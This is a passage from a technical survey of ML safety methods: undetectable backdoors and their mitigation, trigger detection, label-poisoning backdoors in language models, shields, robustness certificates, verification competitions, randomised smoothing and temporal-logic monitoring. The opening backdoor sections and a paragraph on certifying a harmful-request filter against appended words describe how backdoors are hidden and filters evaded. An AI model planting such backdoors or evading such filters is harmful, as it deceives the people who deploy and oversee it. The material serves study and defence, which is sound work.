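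Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in any model from a client who can only run it. The client cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. For some training methods, the trainer can hide a backdoor even from a client who inspects all the weights and training data, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this to hidden faults that no test can detect, however much computing power it uses.

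A backdoored model of this kind is about as accurate on ordinary inputs as one without a backdoor, so their error rates on those inputs don't distinguish them. But the attacker can control the answer to almost any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor may survive some further training. Randomised smoothing, which combines the model's answers to copies of the input with random noise added, helps only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker will change each input.

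### Removing a fault without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses self-correction to remove backdoors that nobody can detect. The paper compares this to washing one's hands without first checking for germs. The method's assumptions are about the ground truth, meaning the correct answers, which the attacker does not control. The suspect model only has to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with random examples.

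A "global" mitigator produces a whole new model, while a "local" one returns a clean answer for a single input, which can take much less computation. Both must give answers that are accurate on average and nearly the same as those of a model the defender could have specified without seeing the suspect one. An attacker then gains almost nothing by choosing one accurate model over another.

The global method works when the ground truth is close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, and in a Fourier-heavy function every nonzero weight has magnitude at least τ. The class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. The mitigator first queries the suspect model to find which parities have large weights. Since the model is close to the ground truth, this list is almost certain to be the same whichever accurate model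 the attacker supplied. The mitigator then estimates the weights from fresh, honest examples, so the new model takes nothing from the suspect one except the list.

The accuracy requirement is strict. For yes-or-no answers, the suspect model may be wrong on at most a (τ/12)² fraction of inputs. If the right answer depends on only three input bits, τ is at least 1/4, which allows one error in 2,304. The new model's error rate is then at most slightly more than four times that, or about one in 576.

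A local method exists for ground truths that are close to linear functions of n real numbers. The inputs fill a bounded region, and the mitigator picks two random points in it that lie on a straight line with x, each uniformly distributed over the region when considered on its own. It draws a line through the model's two answers, reads off the value at x, repeats this several times and takes the median. It cannot use the formula f(x + r) − f(r) here because x + r may fall outside the region. The number of queries does not grow with n, but the errors do. To guarantee a repaired answer within δ of the ideal one, the model must be within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For n = 100 and a tolerance of 1 unit, that is 0.0005 units. The attacker can still choose where the repaired answer falls within the tolerance δ.

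If the noise in the ground truth is not malicious and the defender has some honest examples, a better method reduces the growth in error from a factor of about n to about n^(9/10). For 100 inputs, ignoring constants, the factor falls from 100 to about 63. The error can grow much more for polynomials of degree d, by a factor of about (nd²)^d, which is 729,000 for ten inputs and degree 3. A small distance from the specification still limits the harm, but the constant L in the proportional bound can be too large for the bound to be useful.

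No efficient mitigator can work for every distribution of inputs. One that did would also have to work when all inputs come from a modest list of labelled examples. But someone with that list could answer the mitigator's queries from it, without any model, and so learn the function from examples alone with about the same amount of work. Repair would then take no less work than training a new model, and the defender might as well discard the suspect one. The same is true if the ground truth has no structure, as with the random table.

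All these positive results assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, either over strings of bits or over a convex region. Photographs and sentences are not distributed this way, and there is little reason to expect the right answers about them to be low-degree polynomials. Goldwasser and colleagues seem about right to call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

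### Recognising a trigger

A defender who cannot repair a model may still be able to refuse the inputs that set off its backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class, which differs from f at x* but on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
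4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The trigger must be random because, if the attacker could choose it, the original and altered functions could swap roles, and no defender could do better than guess.

With unlimited computing power, the defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/V, where V is the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Much as in self-correction, the defender predicts the answer at the suspicious input from the function's own answers at random inputs. The defender repeats this with new samples and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the function's answer at the suspicious input.

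Limited computing power changes the result. Any class that is efficient to learn is also efficient to defend. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, the class of all reasonably small circuits is not efficient to defend, because an attacker can scramble a circuit to hide a change to its output on a single input, the trigger.

Decision trees are easier, at least when inputs are uniformly random strings of bits. A leaf at depth k, reached after k yes-or-no questions, receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. Suppose f and f* differ on at most 2⁻⁴⁰ of inputs, about one in a trillion. At the trigger, the two trees reach leaves with opposite answers, and they disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. The two depths must add up to at least 40, so at least one is 20 or more. If f has 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf that deep in f with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about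 0.1%. So the deep leaf is almost always in f*, and the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf the input reaches.

Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the ground truth but leave the trigger to chance. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do the reverse, which seems closer to the bank's problem, since a fraudster chooses which loan application to alter. But their mitigator guarantees only that the attacker has little influence on its answer, which may still be wrong for that application.

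*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that backdoors planted only through training labels are much less secure. Training on those labels amounts to learning the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a simple secret rule became easier to recover as it became easier to plant. For a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both the attack and the recovery stayed at chance.

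The result does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights or hides in the random numbers used for training, as in the 2022 paper. It also assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers, and getting them may be the hardest part in practice.

### Filters for data

Another approach is to leave a faulty program alone and correct its output as people use it. The simplest correction is to cap each answer. For dosing controller B, one line of code that lowers any dose above 10 to 10 is enough to meet the specification. The patient may still get 10 units when the right dose was 2, because the cap only enforces the limit.

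Specifications that relate many answers to each other need more careful correction. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (2023) describes "local filters", which look up a function f at a few points and answer queries with the values of a related function g that is guaranteed to have the desired property. In a good filter, g is not much farther from f than the nearest function with the property is.

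For example, the percentage of a group of patients still alive can never rise over time. Suppose a damaged record gives 90, 5, 70, 60 and 50 for five successive years. A crude filter could replace each number with the lowest one so far, giving 90, 5, 5, 5 and 5. The result never rises, but it has four errors instead of one. Changing the 5 to anything from 70 to 90 would be enough. A good local filter has to make such repairs without reading the whole record, and its answers to separate queries must be consistent with each other.

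Ailon, Chazelle, Seshadhri and Liu published early work on this kind of repair in 2008, and *Properly learning monotone functions via local reconstruction* (2022) applies it to machine learning. Many monotone records fit the undamaged years equally well, so a filter cannot determine that the true figure was, say, 82. Self-correction can recover the true value because only one linear function is close enough to the data.

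### Shields for controllers

When a controller acts in the world, its output must be corrected without waiting for later data. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) add a small component called a shield, which reads the controller's inputs and outputs and immediately changes any output that would break a safety rule. Their example is the traffic lights at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have green lights at the same time, both must have red lights when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red lights before green switches from one road to the other.

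Keeping all the lights red forever would satisfy these rules, but no traffic would move. Bloem and colleagues therefore also require the shield to interfere as little as possible. They planted a bug that made a controller switch the green light directly from the farm road to the highway if the last car left at a rare moment. The shield turns both lights red at that step and otherwise leaves the controller alone. Their software built the shield from the three rules in a fraction of a second, without using the controller's design, so the same shield works for any controller.

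After a violation, the shield may depart from the controller's output for at most k steps. If the controller makes a second mistake in that time, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the rules but no longer limits its departures from the controller's output.

A shield works only if a safe action is still available when it intervenes. The car in the first section has to start braking at least 40 metres from an obstacle, so a shield that first reacts at 30 metres has no safe action left. Bloem and colleagues avoid this by computing in advance all the states from which the shield can keep the system safe whatever inputs come next. The shield intervenes as soon as an output would take the system outside that set, which may be well before anything visibly goes wrong.

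Simpler designs do not look ahead in this way. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) note that a list of if-then rules can block a bad action but can replace it only with a default, which may not always be available. A program that searches for a safe action at each step can find better replacements, but it may choose one that leaves no safe action at the next step.

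A shield's guarantee also depends on what its designers assume about the controller. In Bloem and colleagues' method, designers can assume that the controller always obeys certain rules, which allows a smaller shield. If the controller breaks one of those rules even once, the shield may do anything from then on.

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the shield needs a model of which actions are dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) calls this requirement the main drawback of shielding. The model usually has to come from data, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shield can allow violations if it treats estimated probabilities as exact. The paper's shield instead uses a range for each probability and plans for the worst value in it.

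Suppose the permitted risk is 1% and we estimate from data that an action fails 0.8% of the time, with a plausible range from 0.3% to 1.5%. A shield that uses only the 0.8% estimate always allows the action. A robust shield allows it at most two thirds of the time if the alternative is perfectly safe, because two thirds of 1.5% is 1%. More data narrows the range, so the robust shield can interfere less.

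The guarantee still holds only if the ranges contain the true probabilities. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise proves safety on the real system only with a stated level of confidence. If that level is 95% and the permitted risk is 1%, the total chance of a violation, allowing for misleading data, could be as high as 5% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 6%. Most of this comes from uncertainty about the model, which a stricter limit on risk would not reduce.

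Shields that learn while they operate are weakest at the start, when they have little data. In most test environments in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield that updates its model as the program explores allowed about as many violations as one given the true model. But a version with optimistic estimates treated almost every action as safe until its first update, after 1,000 practice runs.

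## Robustness certificates and the distance to the nearest bad input

We can also ask how far an input is from the nearest input that would get a different answer. This distance matters because sensors are noisy and attackers can alter what a system receives. An image classifier that is right about almost every test photograph may still fail on copies altered too slightly to see. Researchers call these copies adversarial examples.

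*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls a classifier f ε-robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. This is local robustness, because it concerns only inputs near x. A certified radius is an ε for which f has been proved ε-robust at x. The distance from x to the nearest input that f classifies differently may be larger.

For images, researchers mostly use two distances. One is the largest change to any single pixel value, usually given in steps of 1/255 of full brightness. The other is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a straight-line distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by its full range, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

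### Margins and Lipschitz constants

A classifier usually computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Suppose the scores have Lipschitz constant L, so that moving the input by δ moves the list of scores by at most Lδ in straight-line distance. The answer can change only if the gap between the top two scores closes. The shortest way to close it is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up by half the gap each, which moves the list by the gap divided by √2. So the answer cannot change within

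R = gap / (√2 · L)

If the top scores are 5 and 3 and L is 1, R is about 1.41. Computing R takes one run of the network.

Finding a small enough L is difficult. Multiplying the constants of the network's layers always gives a valid L, but it is usually far too large. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give L = 1,024, which cuts the radius in the example to 0.0014. Designers therefore build layers with a constant of 1 and train the network to produce large gaps. Standard attention layers, which language models use, have no overall Lipschitz constant, so the method doesn't apply to them directly.

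Researchers compare these networks by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certificate at a given radius. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists results for a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42, measured as straight-line distance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a 2022 network called AOL has a certified accuracy of 49.0% and an ordinary accuracy of 71.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, a 2025 network called BRONet has a certified accuracy of 12.1% and an ordinary accuracy of 41.2%. The LipNeXt networks do better on nearly every measure, but they do not exceed AOL's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

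### Checking every input in a region

Exhaustive verification also works on networks that nobody designed to be certifiable. Most units in such networks compute max(0, z), so each is either off, with output zero, or on, with output z. Once we fix which units are on, the network is linear and easy to check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations, and verifying such networks is NP-complete in general.

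*Reluplex* (2017) extends a standard solver for linear constraints. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the extended solver lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, fixes the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases only when necessary.

Most leading verifiers now use branch and bound. Suppose a network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) and we want to prove that its output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, which proves only that the sum is at most 2. If we split the range at x = 0, one unit outputs 0 in each half, so the bound falls to 1, which completes the proof. Real verifiers use tighter bounds and may need a huge number of splits.

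The usual test case is the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Its prototype networks have 300 units each, and applying ten safety properties to them gives 186 checks. Early verification took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools completed all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds each. The tools proved that the property holds in 139 checks and found an input that violates it in the other 47.

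These properties, such as the limit on the "clear of conflict" score, cover large regions of inputs. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues treat local robustness as the special case in which the region is a small box around one input. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) verify a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. For every current concentration up to a set limit, they require that concentration plus the peak contribution of the next dose to stay within the limit. If the limit is 20 units and the patient is at 14, the next dose may add at most 6. A separate machine-checked proof shows that the concentration then stays within the limit however long treatment continues. This proof uses a simplified model of the body as a single compartment, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

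The competition grew from 8 teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 13 tools in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, about 94%. It completed all 18 checks on an image network with 138 million parameters, although some of these allowed changes to only a single pixel. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding assistant, solved 3,108.

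Those totals include many fairly easy checks. One of the organisers also supplied some of the best available certifiable image classifiers, and α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each test image:

| Images and permitted change per pixel value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% |

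At 2/255, a wider CIFAR-10 network had higher ordinary accuracy (85.37%) but a certified accuracy of only 60.28%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the images, so the share the network classifies both correctly and robustly could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, distinguish verifiers from falsifiers, which look for violations but may miss some. Only a verifier can prove that there are none, but verifiers have bugs. In the 2026 competition, one tool gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. Many verifiers also model exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that different software can give different verdicts on an input very close to a boundary.

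### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify networks of any size without looking inside them. They take a classifier f, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the input, and record f's answer. They repeat this many times, and a new "smoothed" classifier g returns the most common answer. If f gives the most common answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then g's answer cannot change within a straight-line distance of

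R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326. R is therefore 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The formula works because shifting the image by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily. With two classes, the worst possible f has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. The probability of the original answer then falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − δ/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. In the example, the probability falls from 99% to 91% with a shift of 0.5, to 63% with a shift of 1.0, and to 50% with a shift of 1.16, where g's answer can change.

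Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that p_A is above 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius only to about 2.2.

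More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large set of full-size photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, but only 12% at radius 3.0 with σ = 1. Ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44% as σ rose from 0.25 to 1. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with calculation. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and nearly ten times the certification speed.

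### What a certificate bounds

The answer cannot change within the certified radius, but the certificate guarantees nothing beyond it. For smoothing, Cohen and colleagues prove that for any shift even slightly longer than R, there is a classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed answer changes. A particular network's answer may stay the same much further out, but its certificate gives no reason to expect this.

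The guaranteed limit on harm therefore jumps at R. Suppose the original answer is right and a wrong one does harm H. With R = 1.16, the certificate rules out harm from a disturbance of 1.15, but one of 1.17 could do harm H. Under a proportional bound, a slightly larger disturbance could do only slightly more harm. The scores of a Lipschitz network have such a bound, but it is lost when the network picks the highest score. A controller that outputs a number can keep it. If a pump's dose changes by at most 2 units for each unit of sensor error, an error of 0.1 changes the dose by at most 0.2.

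Certified accuracy limits the average loss. If the test images are typical of those in use and an attacker can change each pixel value by at most 2/255, the first CIFAR-10 network in the table has an expected loss of at most about 0.34H. Without an attacker, it would be about 0.16H. The 0.34H limit is the bound εH from property testing, except that ε now also counts every input the attacker might be able to make the network misclassify.

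A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. A classifier that always returns "cat" has an unlimited radius at every input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that adversarial examples can have certificates too, if the attacker pushes the image far enough into the wrong class. They also warn that certificates may lead users to drop other defences and can help attackers by revealing where searching is pointless. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

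### Nearby errors in high dimensions

In high dimensions, a model can have a low error rate even when most inputs are close to an error. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. After 50 million training examples, the network made no errors on 20 million new points. But when they started from random points on the inner sphere and searched along its surface, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

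They prove that this follows from geometry. If a classifier is wrong on a share μ of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

Among all error sets of a given size, the one furthest from other points on average is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut, so the average distance to a cap is an upper bound for every error set of that size. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√n, and for large n its distribution is close to normal. A cap with share μ therefore starts at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n above the equator. Almost all points are close to the equator (an example of concentration of measure), so that height is also roughly their distance from the cap.

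For n = 500, √n is 22.4. An error share of 1% gives an average distance of at most 2.326/22.4, or about 0.10 of the radius. A share of one in a million gives at most 4.753/22.4, or about 0.21, so making errors 10,000 times rarer only roughly doubles this limit. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface is about 1.27 radii from the equator.

Used in reverse, the formula shows that keeping errors half a radius away on average in 500 dimensions requires an error share below about 3 in 10²⁹. By the 3/ε rule, no feasible number of random tests could confirm that. The bound does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and one of Gilmer and colleagues' simpler networks had none when it was trained on unlimited data. When trained on only a million examples, the same design made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than 300 of the 500 coefficients that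 define its boundary were wrong.

The proof is a sketch that relies on the normal approximation, but the formula closely matched a sample of a million points on the sphere. The bigger question is whether the theorem applies to real data, since it assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and that straight-line distance is the right measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) objects that real images are not spread this way and may lie near a surface of much lower dimension, and concludes that the theorem probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

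Gilmer and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits supports this. They constructed an artificial error set by cutting across the direction in which the digits vary most. The set covers 1% of the digits, but its average distance from a digit is 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. Geometry therefore didn't force those errors to be so close, and better training could move them further away without making them rarer.

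*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) offers a different explanation. If real data lie near a low-dimensional surface, many directions lead off it into regions where the classifier had no training data. This may well matter more for photographs, but it cannot explain the errors in the sphere experiment, which were on the data's own surface. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a robust and almost perfect classifier for the two spheres. This is consistent with the theorem because such a classifier makes almost no errors. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) requires only an accurate classifier to start from, but on the spheres its guarantee covers smaller disturbances than the best possible guarantee would.

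### Probabilistic robustness

Some researchers think it is too strict to require every nearby input to be safe. Probabilistic robustness requires only that most of them be safe. For example, it might require the answer to stay the same for 99.9% of disturbances drawn from a stated distribution.

The two requirements can differ greatly. Suppose a photograph has 150,528 pixel values and is at distance 1 from a flat boundary. An attacker who knows the right direction needs a disturbance of length 1. A random disturbance of length 1 typically moves the photograph only 1/388 of the way to the boundary, because its length is spread over all 150,528 directions. Even at length 50, fewer than one random disturbance in 100 trillion would cross the boundary. Brau and colleagues also note that adversarial disturbances take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large.

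If the disturbances are random, the probabilistic requirement is the sensible one. In the example, it limits the expected loss to 0.1% of H, while a worst-case requirement might reject a good system because of a disturbance that will never occur. The probabilistic requirement is also much easier to check, because the 3/ε rule works for a network of any size. Two tools in the 2026 competition include statistical methods of this kind, and one of them uses these methods for networks too large for its exact analysis.

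The main objection is that an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Even without an attacker, real disturbances are rarely independent from pixel to pixel. Low sun or a smear of dirt on a lens changes thousands of neighbouring pixels together, so a network can pass a test with independent noise and still fail whenever the sun is low. Rare failures also add up, as with the hospital pumps. At 30 frames a second, a failure rate of 0.1% means a wrong answer about every 33 seconds.

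Randomised smoothing partly reconciles the two sides. It converts a probabilistic robustness guarantee for f, that p_A is at least 0.99, into a worst-case guarantee for g, but over a much shorter distance. In an image with 150,528 values, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, while the certified radius is only 1.16.

### Distance and meaning

Both kinds of robustness need a definition of "nearby", and pixel distance does not match how different two images look to people. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel hardly changes its appearance, but if the move switches 1,000 pixels along sharp edges between black and white, the straight-line distance is 31.6, about 27 times the radius of 1.16. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover such shifts or rotations. But changing one pixel by its full range is a distance of only 1.0, which is inside the radius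 even if that pixel is the decimal point in a photographed prescription.

Some certificates use a distance with a clearer meaning. One of the competition's benchmarks tests whether a classifier's answer can change when a camera moves slightly. The best tools proved robustness in 93 of 100 cases and found violations in 6, but the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. Several tools proved robustness in 64 of 72 cases and found violations in the other 8. Those proofs cover only the slants that the second network can produce.

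For text, the natural distance is the number of edits, and brute force can sometimes give a certificate. Suppose a filter recognises a certain harmful request, and an attacker may add up to 20 words at the end to disguise it. A stricter filter can check the full text and each version with the last 1 to 20 words removed, and block the text if the original filter flags any of these 21 versions. One version is always the original request, so the added words cannot get it past the stricter filter. But if each version of a harmless text has a 1% chance of being flagged by mistake, the stricter filter may block up to 21% of harmless texts. And if the 20 extra words could be anywhere in a text of 100 words, the filter would have to check about 5 × 10²⁰ versions.

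Counting edits has the same problem as counting pixels. A paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning, while "Take two tablets" and "Take ten tablets" differ by one word. A medical filter certified to give the same answer after any single-word change must treat those two instructions alike.

The competition's safeNLP benchmark is designed to get closer to meaning. Its developers take a sentence, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot, and generate variants that should mean the same by changing letters, words or the whole sentence. A language model converts each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then checks whether a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing all these lists. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 checks, proving 418 and finding violations in 662.

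A violation here may be less serious than it looks, because the point in the box that causes it might not correspond to any sentence. A proof, though, covers only the small classifier and not the language model that produces the numbers, so it doesn't apply to a new paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box.

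## Runtime verification and degrees of violation over time

Runtime verification checks a system while it runs, whereas engineers usually certify a system before they put it into use. A monitor, usually a small program, reads the system's trace as it grows and checks it against a specification. If the trace breaks a rule, the monitor can raise an alarm or start a simpler backup system, much as a shield replaces a bad command. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents a tool that generates such monitors for robots and aircraft systems, including ones with unverified components. A monitor's verdict covers only the run it has read, but monitoring doesn't require knowledge of how the system works inside.

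A monitor can also measure how badly a trace breaks a rule. As with the dosing controllers, the measure has to fit the harm, and for traces the duration and timing of a violation also matter.

### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a language for writing rules about measurements that change over time. Its simplest statements compare a measurement with a constant, as in "the temperature is below 10". Engineers combine these using "not", "and" and "or", as well as "always", "eventually" and "until". The last three can have time limits, as in "eventually, within 5 seconds".

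Every rule gives a yes-or-no verdict on a trace. It also gives a number, the robustness value, which we can compute as follows:

- A comparison gets its margin. For "below 10", this is 10 minus the temperature.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "always" takes the smallest value over all the moments it covers.
- "Or" takes the larger of two values, and "eventually" takes the largest value over all the moments it covers.

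A positive value means that the trace satisfies the rule, and a negative value means that it breaks the rule. Zero can mean either. Here is a short temperature trace:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 7 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 8 | 6 |
| Margin for "below 10" | 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Margin for "below 7" | 0 | −1.5 | −2.2 | −1 | 1 |

The value of "always below 10" is the smallest number in the third row, 0.8. The value of "eventually below 7" is the largest number in the last row, 1. Joining the two rules with "and" gives 0.8. If the reading at second 2 had been 12, both its margin for "below 10" and the value of "always below 10" would have been −2.

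### What the robustness value guarantees

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, define the distance between two traces as the largest difference between them at any moment. If a trace satisfies a rule, its robustness degree is its distance to the nearest trace that breaks the rule. If it breaks the rule, the degree is minus its distance to the nearest trace that satisfies the rule. Finding the nearest trace can be very hard, but the robustness value is easy to compute. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the robustness value is never larger in size than the robustness degree, so any trace closer to the original than the size of the robustness value gets the same verdict. In the example, if the thermometer was off by less than 0.8 degrees at every reading, the true temperatures at those moments were also below 10.

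The proof works because minimums and maximums do not magnify changes. If every reading moves by at most 0.5, so does every margin, and so does any minimum or maximum of those margins, even when several are nested. A value of 0.8 can therefore fall no lower than 0.3, which is still above zero.

*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) states the same fact as a Lipschitz condition. This fact leads to a proportional bound on harm when harm depends on the worst moment. Suppose damage depends only on the highest temperature and rises by at most $1,000 for each degree above 10. A robustness value of −2 for "always below 10" then means damage of at most $2,000.

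The robustness value can also show that the specification held between readings. Suppose the temperature cannot change by more than one degree per second, and readings are one second apart. Between readings, the temperature is always within half a degree of the nearer one. Half a degree is less than the robustness value of 0.8, so the temperature stayed below 10 the whole time. Fainekos and Pappas prove general conditions for this kind of inference.

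For some rules, the robustness value is smaller in size than the robustness degree. This is harmless when a trace satisfies the rule, because it only understates the margin of safety, but when a trace breaks the rule, it understates the violation. In an example adapted from one of theirs, a robot on a straight track must stay out of two overlapping zones, one from −1 to 2 metres and the other from −2 to 1. A robot at position 0 can leave either zone by moving 1 metre, so the robustness value is −1. It has to move 2 metres to be outside both, so the robustness degree is −2.

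The value can also make a system look better because of what its surroundings do. Yamaguchi and colleagues use the rule that whenever a request signal reaches 3, a grant signal must reach 3 within five time steps. In one trace, the request never rises above 2, and this alone gives a value of +1. In another, the grant falls 2 short, but the value is only −1 because lowering the request by 1 would mean that no grant was required. Their tool can also hold inputs such as the request fixed. The first trace then gets a value of infinity, which shows that the rule never applied, and the second gets −2.

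### Brief spikes and long excursions

The score for "always" depends only on the worst moment. For "always below 10", a second at 12 degrees scores −2, and so does an hour. That is sensible if the danger is that a tank will burst at a certain temperature, but not if the tank holds a vaccine that slowly spoils. Researchers have proposed several other measures for harms that depend on time.

Time robustness measures how long we would have to wait for the verdict to change. It can distinguish the two railway crossings from the first section, whose gates close 2 and 59 seconds late. If both sets of gates are still fully open at the deadline, a margin based on their position at that moment is the same for both crossings. Time robustness tracks harm caused by lateness, but it ignores how far open the gates are in the meantime. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal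 Logic* (2026) proposes a measure that combines space and time, for use in planning vehicle movements.

Weighted edit distance tracks harm that accumulates. *Quantitative monitoring of STL with edit distance* (Jakšić, Bartocci and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the smallest total weight of edits that make a trace acceptable. Changing a reading has a weight equal to the size of the change, and inserting or deleting one has a weight equal to the largest possible change. For "always at most 10", the repair with the least weight lowers every excessive reading to 10, so the distance is the sum of the excesses. With one reading per second, it is 2 for the one-second spike and 7,200 for the hour. Like ordinary edit distance, the measure tolerates small delays, because a few insertions and deletions can realign a late signal.

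The sum depends on how often the sensor takes readings, and it grows with the length of the trace. Jakšić and colleagues therefore also offer a normalised version, which divides the sum by the trace's length and the sensor's range. This makes different sensors easier to compare but can hide a serious event in a long record. If the sensor's range is 20 degrees, the hour at 12 degrees gives a normalised distance of about 0.4% in a one-day trace and 0.001% in a one-year trace, although the vaccine absorbs the same heat in both.

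Harm can also depend on the total time a measurement spends out of range. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds an operator that requires a condition to hold for at least a given total time within a window, and shows that ordinary signal temporal logic cannot express such rules. One of its examples is an artificial pancreas, whose user may be harmed by brief but too frequent episodes of low blood sugar. Another is the electrical standard IEEE 1547-2018, which limits the overvoltage that a generator such as a solar installation may cause on the grid. The voltage may never exceed twice its normal peak. In any one minute, it may exceed 1.7 times the normal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in total, 1.4 times for at most 3 milliseconds, and 1.3 times for at most 16 milliseconds.

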